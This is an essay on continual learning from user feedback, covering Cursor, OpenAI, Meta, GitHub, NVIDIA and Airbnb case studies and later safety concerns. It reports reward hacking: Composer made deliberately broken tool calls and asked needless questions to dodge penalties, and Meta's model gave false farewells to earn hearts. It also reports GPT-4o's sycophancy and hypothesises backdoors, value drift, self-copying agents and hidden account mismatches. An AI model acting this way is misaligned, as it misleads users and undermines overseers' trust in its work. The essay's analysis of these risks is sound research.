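The best measurement of the benefit of training on recent user conversations comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers trained two copies of one checkpoint, one on conversations with the latest model and the other on conversations with earlier models. Both copies wrote new answers during training, so only the conversations leading up to those answers differed in age. In a live test, the copy trained on the newer conversations scored 10.6% higher on how much active users engaged and 1.6% higher on how widely people used it.

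Meta's reward models also went out of date. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with human raters on 72.5% of comparisons from the September batch but only 57.2% of those from October, where guessing would get 50%. Old feedback can still help, though. Fallah and colleagues' CLaaS did better, up to a point, when it reused each record for several updates.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

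Live training exposed two faults in Composer's reward. One was that Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task.

Training can make broken commands more common even if no one rewards them. Suppose, for illustration, that Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time and scores 1 for success and −1 for failure. Real attempts then average −0.6, so training makes them less likely. A broken command gets no score because the example never reaches the trainer. Since the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, broken commands become more common as real attempts become rarer. Cursor fixed the fault by keeping the broken commands in the data and scoring them as failures.

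The other fault was that Composer could avoid a penalty for risky code by asking the programmer a clarifying question, because part of its reward came from the edits it made. Sometimes a question is the right response, but the reward never shifted back to favour making the edit, and the share of responses that contained edits began to fall. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward function, though Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula.

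Tab's reward is also zero when the model does nothing. That suits a completion model, which runs at every keystroke and should usually suggest nothing, but a programmer who gives an agent a job wants it done. An accounts assistant trained with the same fault might query every difficult invoice and leave the clerk to work out the answer.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are riskier in live training but harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users notice that their work isn't getting done, and their complaints help the developer find the fault. This is plausible for programming, where bad code tends to fail visibly for the person who asked for it, but less so when users like the fault.

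### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

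According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory, and a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If thumbs have weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1, the totals are

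honest: 0.9 + 0.5*w*
flattering: 0.7 + 0.9*w*.

Training favours the honest answer as long as *w* is below 0.5. Above that, it favours flattery, even though the primary signal still scores the honest answer higher by the same margin.

The thumbs ratings very probably contributed to the change, but it is uncertain how much, and OpenAI hasn't shown that they would have been enough to cause the problem alone. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish results for a version trained without the new signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs ratings as part of how it normally shapes its models, so they may have influenced earlier versions without causing such obvious trouble.

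Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the product. Those measures were unlikely to catch sycophancy, because people who enjoy flattery will also rate it highly and choose it over a blunter answer. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results with users. It later called that the wrong decision.

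Afterwards OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It committed to treat faults of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when live comparisons look good, and to give more weight to expert testers' impressions. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. It had released this update without much explanation, and promised to announce even minor ones in future. It began revising how it uses feedback to favour long-term satisfaction, but did not commit in either account to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

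The episode shows that pooled feedback can make a model worse for everyone in a single update, since even people who had never rated an answer got the flattering model.

### Meta's chat characters

Nie and colleagues describe a longer series of releases for Meta's characters. Meta built 15 versions from its open model Llama 3.1 and released eight of them between August 2024 and April 2025. It ran seven-day trials comparing the new versions with the one already in use, usually with 10% of traffic in each group. The trials measured breadth, the average share of periods in which people used the characters at all, and depth, the average amount of use among those who used them. Seven of the eight released versions raised both.

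Meta used users' conversations in training, but hired annotators provided the main judgements. Meta filtered private and unsafe material out of the conversations, and annotators then chose the more engaging of two possible replies. Meta trained the main reward model on their choices. It also had candidate models write several replies to a user's message, kept the highest-scoring one if it was good enough, and trained the next version on it.

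Users' reactions played a smaller part. Meta trained models to predict whether a person would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and used the predictions only to help choose among those replies. It decided against reinforcement learning directly on the reactions, because that would teach a model to be wordy and flattering. People often gave the thumbs-up to the final answer instead of to a useful clarifying question, and many gave it at the end of a chat, when the model was being effusive.

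Version 12 was the one clear failure. A reward model trained on user conversations scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But a second reward model, trained on conversations with Meta's internal testers, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. With real users, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The model also used far more emojis. Training had evidently exploited quirks of the first reward model instead of producing replies that people liked better. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning, and the next three versions did better, but a threshold based on one failure is only a rough guide.

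These trials are some of the best public evidence that repeated training on data pooled from users can keep improving a released product, by the developer's own measure. They don't isolate the effect of users' conversations, because new versions also brought other changes, such as image generation, which alone raised breadth by 1.7% in one release. The measure also wouldn't transfer well to office work. People who chat longer with a fictional character are probably enjoying it, but a clerk may spend longer with an accounts assistant because its mistakes need correcting.

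Another Meta team did isolate the effect of users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of the company's general assistant, differing only in the weight they gave to a model that predicted whether a reply would get a heart emoji. They then tried each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
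|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so a 28% rise means roughly 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. People often leave a heart as they say goodbye, and the version trained with the most weight on hearts began saying goodbye to users who weren't leaving. One user who typed gibberish got a farewell each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Helpfulness fell by 16%, so Han and colleagues' view that it was largely maintained seems generous.

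The versions differed only in that weight, so the trial gives much better evidence of cause and effect than the accounts of Composer or GPT-4o. But Han and colleagues don't report that Meta made either trained version its standard assistant.

### GitHub's volunteers and complaints

In 2025, GitHub described in detail how it trains the Copilot model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It first trained the model on finished code changes that its own programmers had submitted for review. The resulting model was overcautious and performed worse than an ordinary language model, because those records didn't include the order of people's edits or the moments when they rightly left the code alone. GitHub then recorded employee volunteers' editing sessions, and training on those produced its first model to beat the ordinary ones.

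Outside users influenced later versions of GitHub's model without supplying training text. Programmers complained that the model interrupted too much, so GitHub added more training examples in which the right action was to suggest nothing. It also tested promising candidates on a small share of real requests before deciding what to release. Nearly thirty candidates failed to replace the May version over the summer of 2025.

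| Release, compared with the model then in use | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate of hiding suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% |
| May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% |
| November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% |

If the acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that people accept, the May release left the number of accepted suggestions unchanged (0.812 × 1.232 = 1.00) and the November release cut it by about 4% (0.755 × 1.265 = 0.96). Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a programmer minds interruptions, and GitHub reports that some users wanted a more assertive model. One model can't satisfy both those users and the ones who want fewer interruptions, so everyone gets the default that the majority prefers.

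In this project's reinforcement learning, the reward came from a large reasoning model that judged suggestions, not from users' reactions. GitHub credited Microsoft employees' data with raising the acceptance rate in several programming languages, but gave no figures.

### Hours at Cursor, months for general models

| Product | How often new versions came out |
|---|---|
| Tab | Every 1.5 to 2 hours during training, including data collection |
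| Composer | As often as every five hours |
| Meta's chat characters | About every five weeks on average |
| GitHub's edit suggestions | One month apart, then six |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Five major updates in about a year |

How long feedback takes to reach users in a new model depends on when it was given, as well as on the time between releases. Feedback from the last day of data collection can be included once the model is trained and tested, but anything collected later is delayed until another version. The newest data used for GPT-6 Astra was about four weeks old when OpenAI released the model, and Microsoft took less than six weeks to get Copilot users' prompts into a released coding model. According to Jain, most other developers release new models every few months and train them on fixed datasets or the work of paid raters.

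Cursor can release new versions faster partly because its users accept or reject a Tab suggestion almost immediately and usually react to Composer's work within an hour. Software can also check much of the work. A developer of a general model has to consider medical questions, emotional conversations and many other uses, and OpenAI's experience suggests that good results from a few users over a few days are not enough to show that a new version is safe to release.

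Office work would slow the cycle down whatever training system the developer used, because some errors are discovered only at the end of the month. Jackson and colleagues similarly expect that as coding agents take on longer jobs, feedback will arrive less often but be clearer, because users will be judging finished work.

### Has one workplace's assistant learned its own job?

Cursor, OpenAI, Meta and GitHub each gave the improved model to a whole user base. A programmer who undoes Composer's edit changes the next checkpoint very slightly, and competitors of that programmer's firm get the same checkpoint. This is learning across deployments, and it doesn't show that Composer got better at following the firm's own conventions. Jackson and colleagues report no comparison between firms whose data Cursor trained on and firms that kept theirs private. They are still exploring how to tailor Composer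 to particular organisations.

Two companies have come closer by retraining models for their own staff. NVIDIA's internal assistant answers questions for more than 30,000 employees. Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, collected 495 thumbs-downs over three months, on roughly 2% of the questions asked. The assistant made some of its mistakes because it lacked knowledge of the company. For example, it took "RESS planning team" to mean resource planning, when RESS is NVIDIA's abbreviation for Real Estate and Site Services.

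NVIDIA retrained the small models that reword questions and send them to the right source. The rewording model became 3.7% more accurate on a test built from the same artificially expanded set of mistakes as its training data. For directing questions, a model with 8 billion weights replaced one with 70 billion. It was much faster and 96% accurate. But errors in rewording and directing questions accounted for less than a tenth of the complaints from NVIDIA's staff, so the retraining did not address most complaints.

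The evidence is stronger for Airbnb's customer-support assistant. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the assistant finds relevant policies and drafts replies for support staff. In a pilot, 40 staff assessed its work on more than 5,000 real cases. They chose between two drafts, said whether they had used one and why, judged the documents the assistant had found, and pointed out any that were missing. Airbnb trained the assistant's models on the earliest 90% of this data and tested them on the rest.

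The retrained system found 70.8% of the relevant documents, up from 63.4%, and its helpfulness score rose from 0.658 to 0.713. Staff used its drafts 4.5% more often. Retraining on Airbnb's older style of assessment, which people completed separately from live support work, had already raised helpfulness to 0.691, so about 60% of the helpfulness gain didn't depend on collecting feedback during the job. Collecting it during the job did help cut the time between updates from three months to weeks.

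This shows one company's AI system getting better at that company's work through its staff's judgements. The system didn't learn its job as a trainee does, because staff filled in detailed assessments, engineers ran the retraining, and a person still decided what to send. The main results cover only a comparison of one retrained system with its starting point, so they don't show whether gains would keep building over several rounds. Few workplaces could supply as much feedback. Airbnb's staff each assessed about 11 cases a day, so the team could cover 5,000 in under 12 working days, while a single clerk at the builders' merchant would need nearly two years at that rate.

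## Must lessons reach the weights, or will longer memory do?

Airbnb could retrain its assistant because 40 support staff produced thousands of detailed judgements. The builders' merchant has only one clerk and a file of notes, and would benefit from knowing whether notes are a stopgap or a lasting way for an AI worker to learn. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that researchers now treat continual learning largely as a problem of managing the context. Critics of that approach think an AI worker will never do a whole job well until its lessons go into its weights.

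### Patel's argument for the weights

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this case in June 2026 in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argues that developers can't find out before release what people inside organisations will want from a model or which mistakes it will tend to make there, because these become clear only once the model is working in those organisations. Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of an AI developer's computing goes on running models for users, and complains that this work does almost nothing to improve the model.

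The premise holds for facts like Harcourt's 5%, which a model could not have learned in earlier training. But Patel exaggerates the waste. Microsoft, OpenAI and Cursor already train on some of their users' work, and business contracts prohibit training on much of the rest.

Patel also argues that many jobs can't be practised in a simulator. Reinforcement learning needs a task that software can score, and with today's methods the model must repeat the task many times from the same starting point. Coding meets both conditions, because a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a program. An order on Amazon's website is just as easy to score, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. Developers can get round this by building copies of popular websites, but they can't rerun an election or a court case, and the result may come months after the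 decision that mattered.

Bookkeeping is somewhere in between. A developer can invent invoices with known answers but would struggle to simulate how a real supplier reacts to a disputed bill.

Even where practice is impossible, lessons don't necessarily have to go into the weights. Patel accepts that models need far more training examples than people do, so ordinary training is a poor way to learn from a handful of Harcourt invoices. This part of the argument supports looking for a better learning algorithm more than it supports training current models on their logs.

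The remaining premise is that a context can't keep growing. To avoid repeating calculations, the computer stores two lists of numbers for each token in the context, at every layer of the model. The space this takes is

2 × layers × numbers per list × bytes per number × tokens.

A model with 70 billion weights might have 80 layers, 1,024 numbers per list and 2 bytes per number. Each token would need about 328 kilobytes of memory, so the 6 million tokens from the accounts assistant's six months of work would need about 2 terabytes. An adapter with 0.4% as many weights as the model takes up 0.56 gigabytes, no matter how many days of work it is trained on. Patel adds that people compress what they learn, which helps them generalise.

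This is a good objection to a context that holds everything, and a stronger one to a context that pools many firms' work. It is much weaker against notes, because six months of plain text fits in a few tens of megabytes, and the harness can keep that text on disk and load only the page about Harcourt.

Patel responded to the argument for notes in August, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. In Patel's example, a beginner tries the saxophone once and writes down advice for another beginner, who does the same for the next. Patel argues that no amount of advice would let a beginner play well on the first attempt, because the skill has to build up in the player.

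Some office skills probably are like this, such as sensing which small discrepancy is worth a phone call. A little evidence supports this. MetaClaw's agent had written rules but kept leaving a field out of a log entry until it was trained. Qin and colleagues' research agents started faster with saved experience but got no better at improving a solution. But a language model already knows a good deal about bookkeeping. Most of what it lacks on its first day at the merchant is information about the firm, which someone can write down in a sentence.

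### Did Patel's new forecast change the argument?

In November Patel shortened a forecast for superintelligence, which earlier in the year Patel would have put at least most of a decade away. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gives a new date of 2030 at the latest for AI that matches the best experts in every field. The main reason is that AI research, like mathematics, has many results that software can score.

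Eleven days later, Patel repeated the central complaint of the June argument, despite what could look like a retreat from it. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) still claims that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Patel remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do a video editor's job.

Patel now expects a remedy sooner. AI research meets the June conditions for fast progress unusually well, because a developer can score many experiments inside a data centre. Patel expects automated researchers to make years of progress in one year and to produce systems that are capable in the general way people are. Patel seems to assume that somebody will supply the missing abilities, so the forecast is not evidence that notes and long contexts will be enough.

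### The case for a longer context

People who disagree with Patel can grant that training is inefficient, since a developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. They care more about how fast the finished model learns within a session, and training on a wide variety of tasks seems to improve that. A new employee may need six months of experience to become useful, but a model might get the same benefit by reading six months of its own work every morning.

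Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has leaned towards this view. Transformer reports that in August 2025 he cited "some evidence" that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. In February 2026, he suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that broad training and a context of a million tokens might already be enough.

Models still have trouble with long contexts. Amodei suggested to Patel that this may be because developers train a model on short contexts and then let customers use long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills from short tasks don't carry over well to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark. A developer could equally conclude that it should train on longer contexts, which would be expensive but wouldn't require a new kind of learning.

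The researcher Nathan Lambert is more confident and expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, claims more modestly in the same Transformer article that models could transform the economy even if they never learned continually. That could be true even if Patel is right that such models can't do whole jobs.

Cost is a problem for the long-context view. Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, defend fine-tuning partly because it avoids expensive long contexts. At the prices worked out earlier, working with six months of history would cost the merchant at least $120 a day, a serious expense next to a junior clerk's wages. Prices are falling quickly, but the history also gets longer every day.

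### Was continual learning solved in 2026?

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" during 2026, according to Transformer. By early December, whether his prediction had come true depended heavily on what counted as a satisfying solution.

Notes had become much more useful to AI agents. In Huang and colleagues' simulated workplaces, agents scored much higher when they used saved experience, although they were slow to correct outdated notes. Cursor was updating the weights of its Composer model from live use several times a day, but each update changed the model for every user.

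On 27 October, Google publicised the most relevant new research, a method it calls sleep. According to the Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model first holds new information in fast, temporary components. During a scheduled sleep, it stops taking input, switches on small groups of dormant weights and trains them to store that information. Because new facts get fresh weights, they don't overwrite old ones. The model then generates practice examples that mix its knowledge of different fields, and trains on those that pass a filter.

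When the researchers used the method to teach a model one unfamiliar language after another, the model lost almost none of its earlier ability, whereas a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning forgot the earlier languages. The other tests covered recall from very long texts, facts from documents, and maths. None of the tests had the model do a job. The paper behind the method had been public since September 2025.

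Researchers have also had models edit weights directly. In an MIT experiment described by The Rio Times, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a 500-problem maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. But GPT-6 Astra was much more capable than the model it edited, and maths problems have known answers, unlike a month of supplier invoices.

Douglas's prediction looks partly right if good notes count as learning, but wrong so far if Douglas meant an assistant whose weights keep changing as it learns a customer's job. Anthropic still promised customers that the weights behind each model ID would stay fixed, and Google hadn't announced plans to put sleep into a product.

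### Why keep lessons in text?

Some people would prefer to keep lessons out of the weights even if training worked well. Letta, a company that makes software for agents with memory, argued in December 2025 for storing lessons as readable text, which people can inspect, correct and move to a new model.

A clerk can correct a note far more easily than an adapter, as with Harcourt's refund. An adapter is also hard to move, because Δ is a set of adjustments to one particular θ. The same numbers would be close to meaningless if added to another model's weights, and they might not fit if that model's tables were a different size. When a developer retires a model, the firm has to train a new adapter from its saved records, but it can use its notes immediately with the new model or a competitor's.

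A firm could combine the two methods by keeping its written records as the master copy and rebuilding an adapter from them, much as a programmer recompiles a program from its source code.

Storing lessons as text has drawbacks. A firm could in principle read a store of ten thousand notes, but it may never read most of them, and reading a note doesn't show how the model will apply it. Experts often can't put into words what they do well, so some of their knowledge never gets into the notes. Text is also easy to copy. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay in a series on agents that learn after release, points out that an agent could reproduce itself by copying the files that define its behaviour, without stealing any weights.

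*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* nevertheless considers it plausible that readable methods could automate most white-collar jobs. It expects weight updates to matter more for the hardest research, and quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes on this point. He doubts that any model could use its context alone to invent a series of new fields, each building on the last and all unlike anything in its training data.

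Mathematics shows how high that bar is. Patel notes that an OpenAI system has solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, but also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can find profound new fields of mathematics. Posting invoices for a builders' merchant is much closer to the work that notes can support.

### Sutton and Javed: agents that never stop learning

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the phrase "continual learning" is redundant because all learning is continual. He has founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student, to build agents that learn constantly from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue from what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it roughly and must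 keep updating that approximation.

They also call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". But Cursor relied heavily on synthetic tasks to train Composer 2.5, which suggests otherwise, at least for programming.

The big world hypothesis is a good reason for an accounts assistant to keep learning. Suppliers change their terms, staff leave, and no simulator will include every arrangement the merchant makes. But an agent can also update its notes as things change. To show that the weights have to change, Sutton and Javed also need to claim that some of what matters can't be written down, as in Patel's saxophone argument.

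Sutton believes catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that regularly resets a few of a network's least useful units to keep the network able to learn. A cure would remove one big obstacle, but an agent that learns from its own experience would still need a reliable way to tell whether the experience went well. Many of the models in Kongsilp's simulated shop lacked one.

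Oak Lab aims to build a model with a trillion weights that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. This is still an ambition, and the case for it rests more on how people and animals learn than on workplace results.

### What happens when every copy learns the same lesson?

A human trainee's lesson usually stays with the trainee unless somebody passes it on. An AI worker's lesson could reach every copy of the model overnight, which would be especially valuable for rare events. Suppose an assistant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of meeting a particular invoice fraud. On average it would wait 83 years. The chance that at least one of *N* assistants meets the fraud this month is

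1 − 0.999ᴺ,

or 63% for 1,000 assistants and more than 99% for 5,000.

Another 5,000 assistants would add almost nothing for that fraud. In a December 2025 passage quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel expected pooled learning in general to level off like this, with the first thousand AI consultants each learning a great deal and the next thousand less. A bigger pool would still help with rarer events.

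By August, Patel was stressing the commercial advantages of pooling. The best model attracts more difficult work, which would make it better still. Patel suggests that developers might subsidise firms that let them train on their sessions, or withhold the best models from firms that refuse. Private weights would also tie a firm to its supplier, as within-user learning does in Hagiu and Wright's model, but a firm that keeps its lessons in text can take most of them to another supplier.

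Shared weights are also cheaper to run. At each step, a GPU has to fetch the weights from memory, and one fetch can serve many answers. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it is writing more than 2,400 answers at once. A large company might keep its own fully retrained copy that busy, but a single user's private copy could run at less than a hundredth of the efficiency. Adapters largely avoid this problem because many of them can share one main model.

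Mistakes in shared weights would spread as widely as good lessons. A trainee who subtracts every rebate, including those with conditions attached, puts errors in one firm's accounts. A model that learned the same rule could do this at thousands of firms, much as GPT-4o's flattery reached all its users.

Some users may teach bad lessons on purpose. Patel asks how a developer would stop them from planting a backdoor, a hidden instruction that takes effect only when a particular signal appears. For example, a user might try to teach the shared model to approve any invoice with a certain phrase in the footer. When a customer submits a whole dataset for fine-tuning, the provider can search it for such patterns. But *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that an attacker could feed a constantly learning agent one harmless-looking example at a time.

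Confidential facts could leak in the same way. Even if a shared model learned nothing from a single remark about Harcourt's 5% discount, it might learn the figure from months of invoices entered at 95% of face value. A rival merchant could then ask the model what discount to expect and get the right answer.

A developer could accept a lesson into shared weights only after several unconnected firms had taught it. That would keep out Harcourt's terms and many simple errors. But it would also delay useful lessons that one firm had learned first, and those are where a large pool ought to help most. An attacker with enough accounts could also get past the rule by imitating several firms.

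### Would the tested system still be the one in use?

Before release, a developer tests a model with weights θ₀ and the starting memory *s*₀ that its harness supplies. After *n* updates, the customer is using a system with weights θₙ and memory *s*ₙ. Tests of the first system may reveal little about the second, and much safety work assumes that the weights won't change. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, makes this point about training from human or AI feedback, which developers normally apply to a single, fixed base model. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* raises the same concern about technical alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

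A model could lose skills after release, and its values (what it tends to favour when goals conflict) could also shift. During ordinary training, a developer can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour, but at work the rewards come from the job itself. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this with people whose honesty slips because their employer pays them by the billable hour. An accounts assistant that gets high scores for closing the month quickly might learn to hide mismatches in a miscellaneous account.

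Something similar has already happened on a small scale. Cursor's Composer model learned to make broken tool calls on purpose because live training didn't penalise them. This was a narrow behaviour rather than a change in broad values, but Cursor didn't want or expect it.

Good behaviour might also fade from disuse. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* notes that a model's trained refusal of harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, with nothing separating it. An accounts assistant rarely has to refuse anything dangerous. Kongsilp's customer-service model lost much of its skill at telecoms tasks while it was learning mainly from airline cases. Refusals might not decay as easily as telecoms skills, but the result gives the concern some empirical support.

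More speculatively, an agent might think about its own goals, notice that some conflict, and settle on a simpler principle that covers them all. Today most such reasoning is lost when the session ends. An agent that learned continually could save its conclusion, and copies with the same memory could adopt it. The essay predicts that agents will reflect in this way, but acknowledges that several other researchers disagree.

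Keeping the weights fixed doesn't entirely remove the testing problem, because an assistant with six months of notes is different from the one its developer tested. Testers can write artificial memories, but these are unlikely to reproduce months of real events in which each note led to the next. Developers also sometimes remove dangerous information from the training text, and this would be less effective if a model could study the missing material after release.

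### Test, limit, undo

Developers could test every checkpoint. Cursor already runs automated tests before each Composer release, and The Rio Times reports that the researchers who let a model edit its own weights want a person to approve every version it makes. Thorough safety testing may take longer than the gap between updates, though. Patel proposes that any government inspections happen monthly or quarterly instead of once before release, but a quarterly inspection of a model that changes daily would examine about one version in 90.

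A developer could let its model learn constantly inside the company and release only snapshots it had finished testing. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes this arrangement as plausible. Customers would still use fixed weights, though the lessons in them would be somewhat more recent. Competition might shorten the tests. Patel observes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for four months before releasing it, and that in a market where models learn mainly from use, such a delay would give competitors four months of extra lessons.

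The developer also has to keep comparing new versions with the original. If a test allows a one-point drop from the previous version, 30 daily updates could lower a safety score by 30 points without any update failing the test.

Another safeguard is to limit how far learning can take the model. With π₀ as the tested model's probabilities and πₙ as the current model's, a developer could require

average KL(πₙ ‖ π₀) ≤ ε,

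where ε is the largest change it will accept. This would restrain gradual drift. An average can hide a rare but serious change, however, and a backdoor that opens once in a million requests would barely affect it. Text makes a different kind of limit possible, because a filter can examine what the agent has actually kept. Developers could also repeat some of the training in honest and careful behaviour before each new version goes out.

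Finally, the developer can keep earlier versions and return to one if something goes wrong, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. It could also hold back each update until a monitor had approved the work it was based on. Both measures depend on somebody noticing the fault. Returning to an old checkpoint also discards every good lesson learned since, and it doesn't reverse payments the faulty version made. If that version also wrote notes, restoring θ leaves its mistakes in *s*, where the old model will read them.
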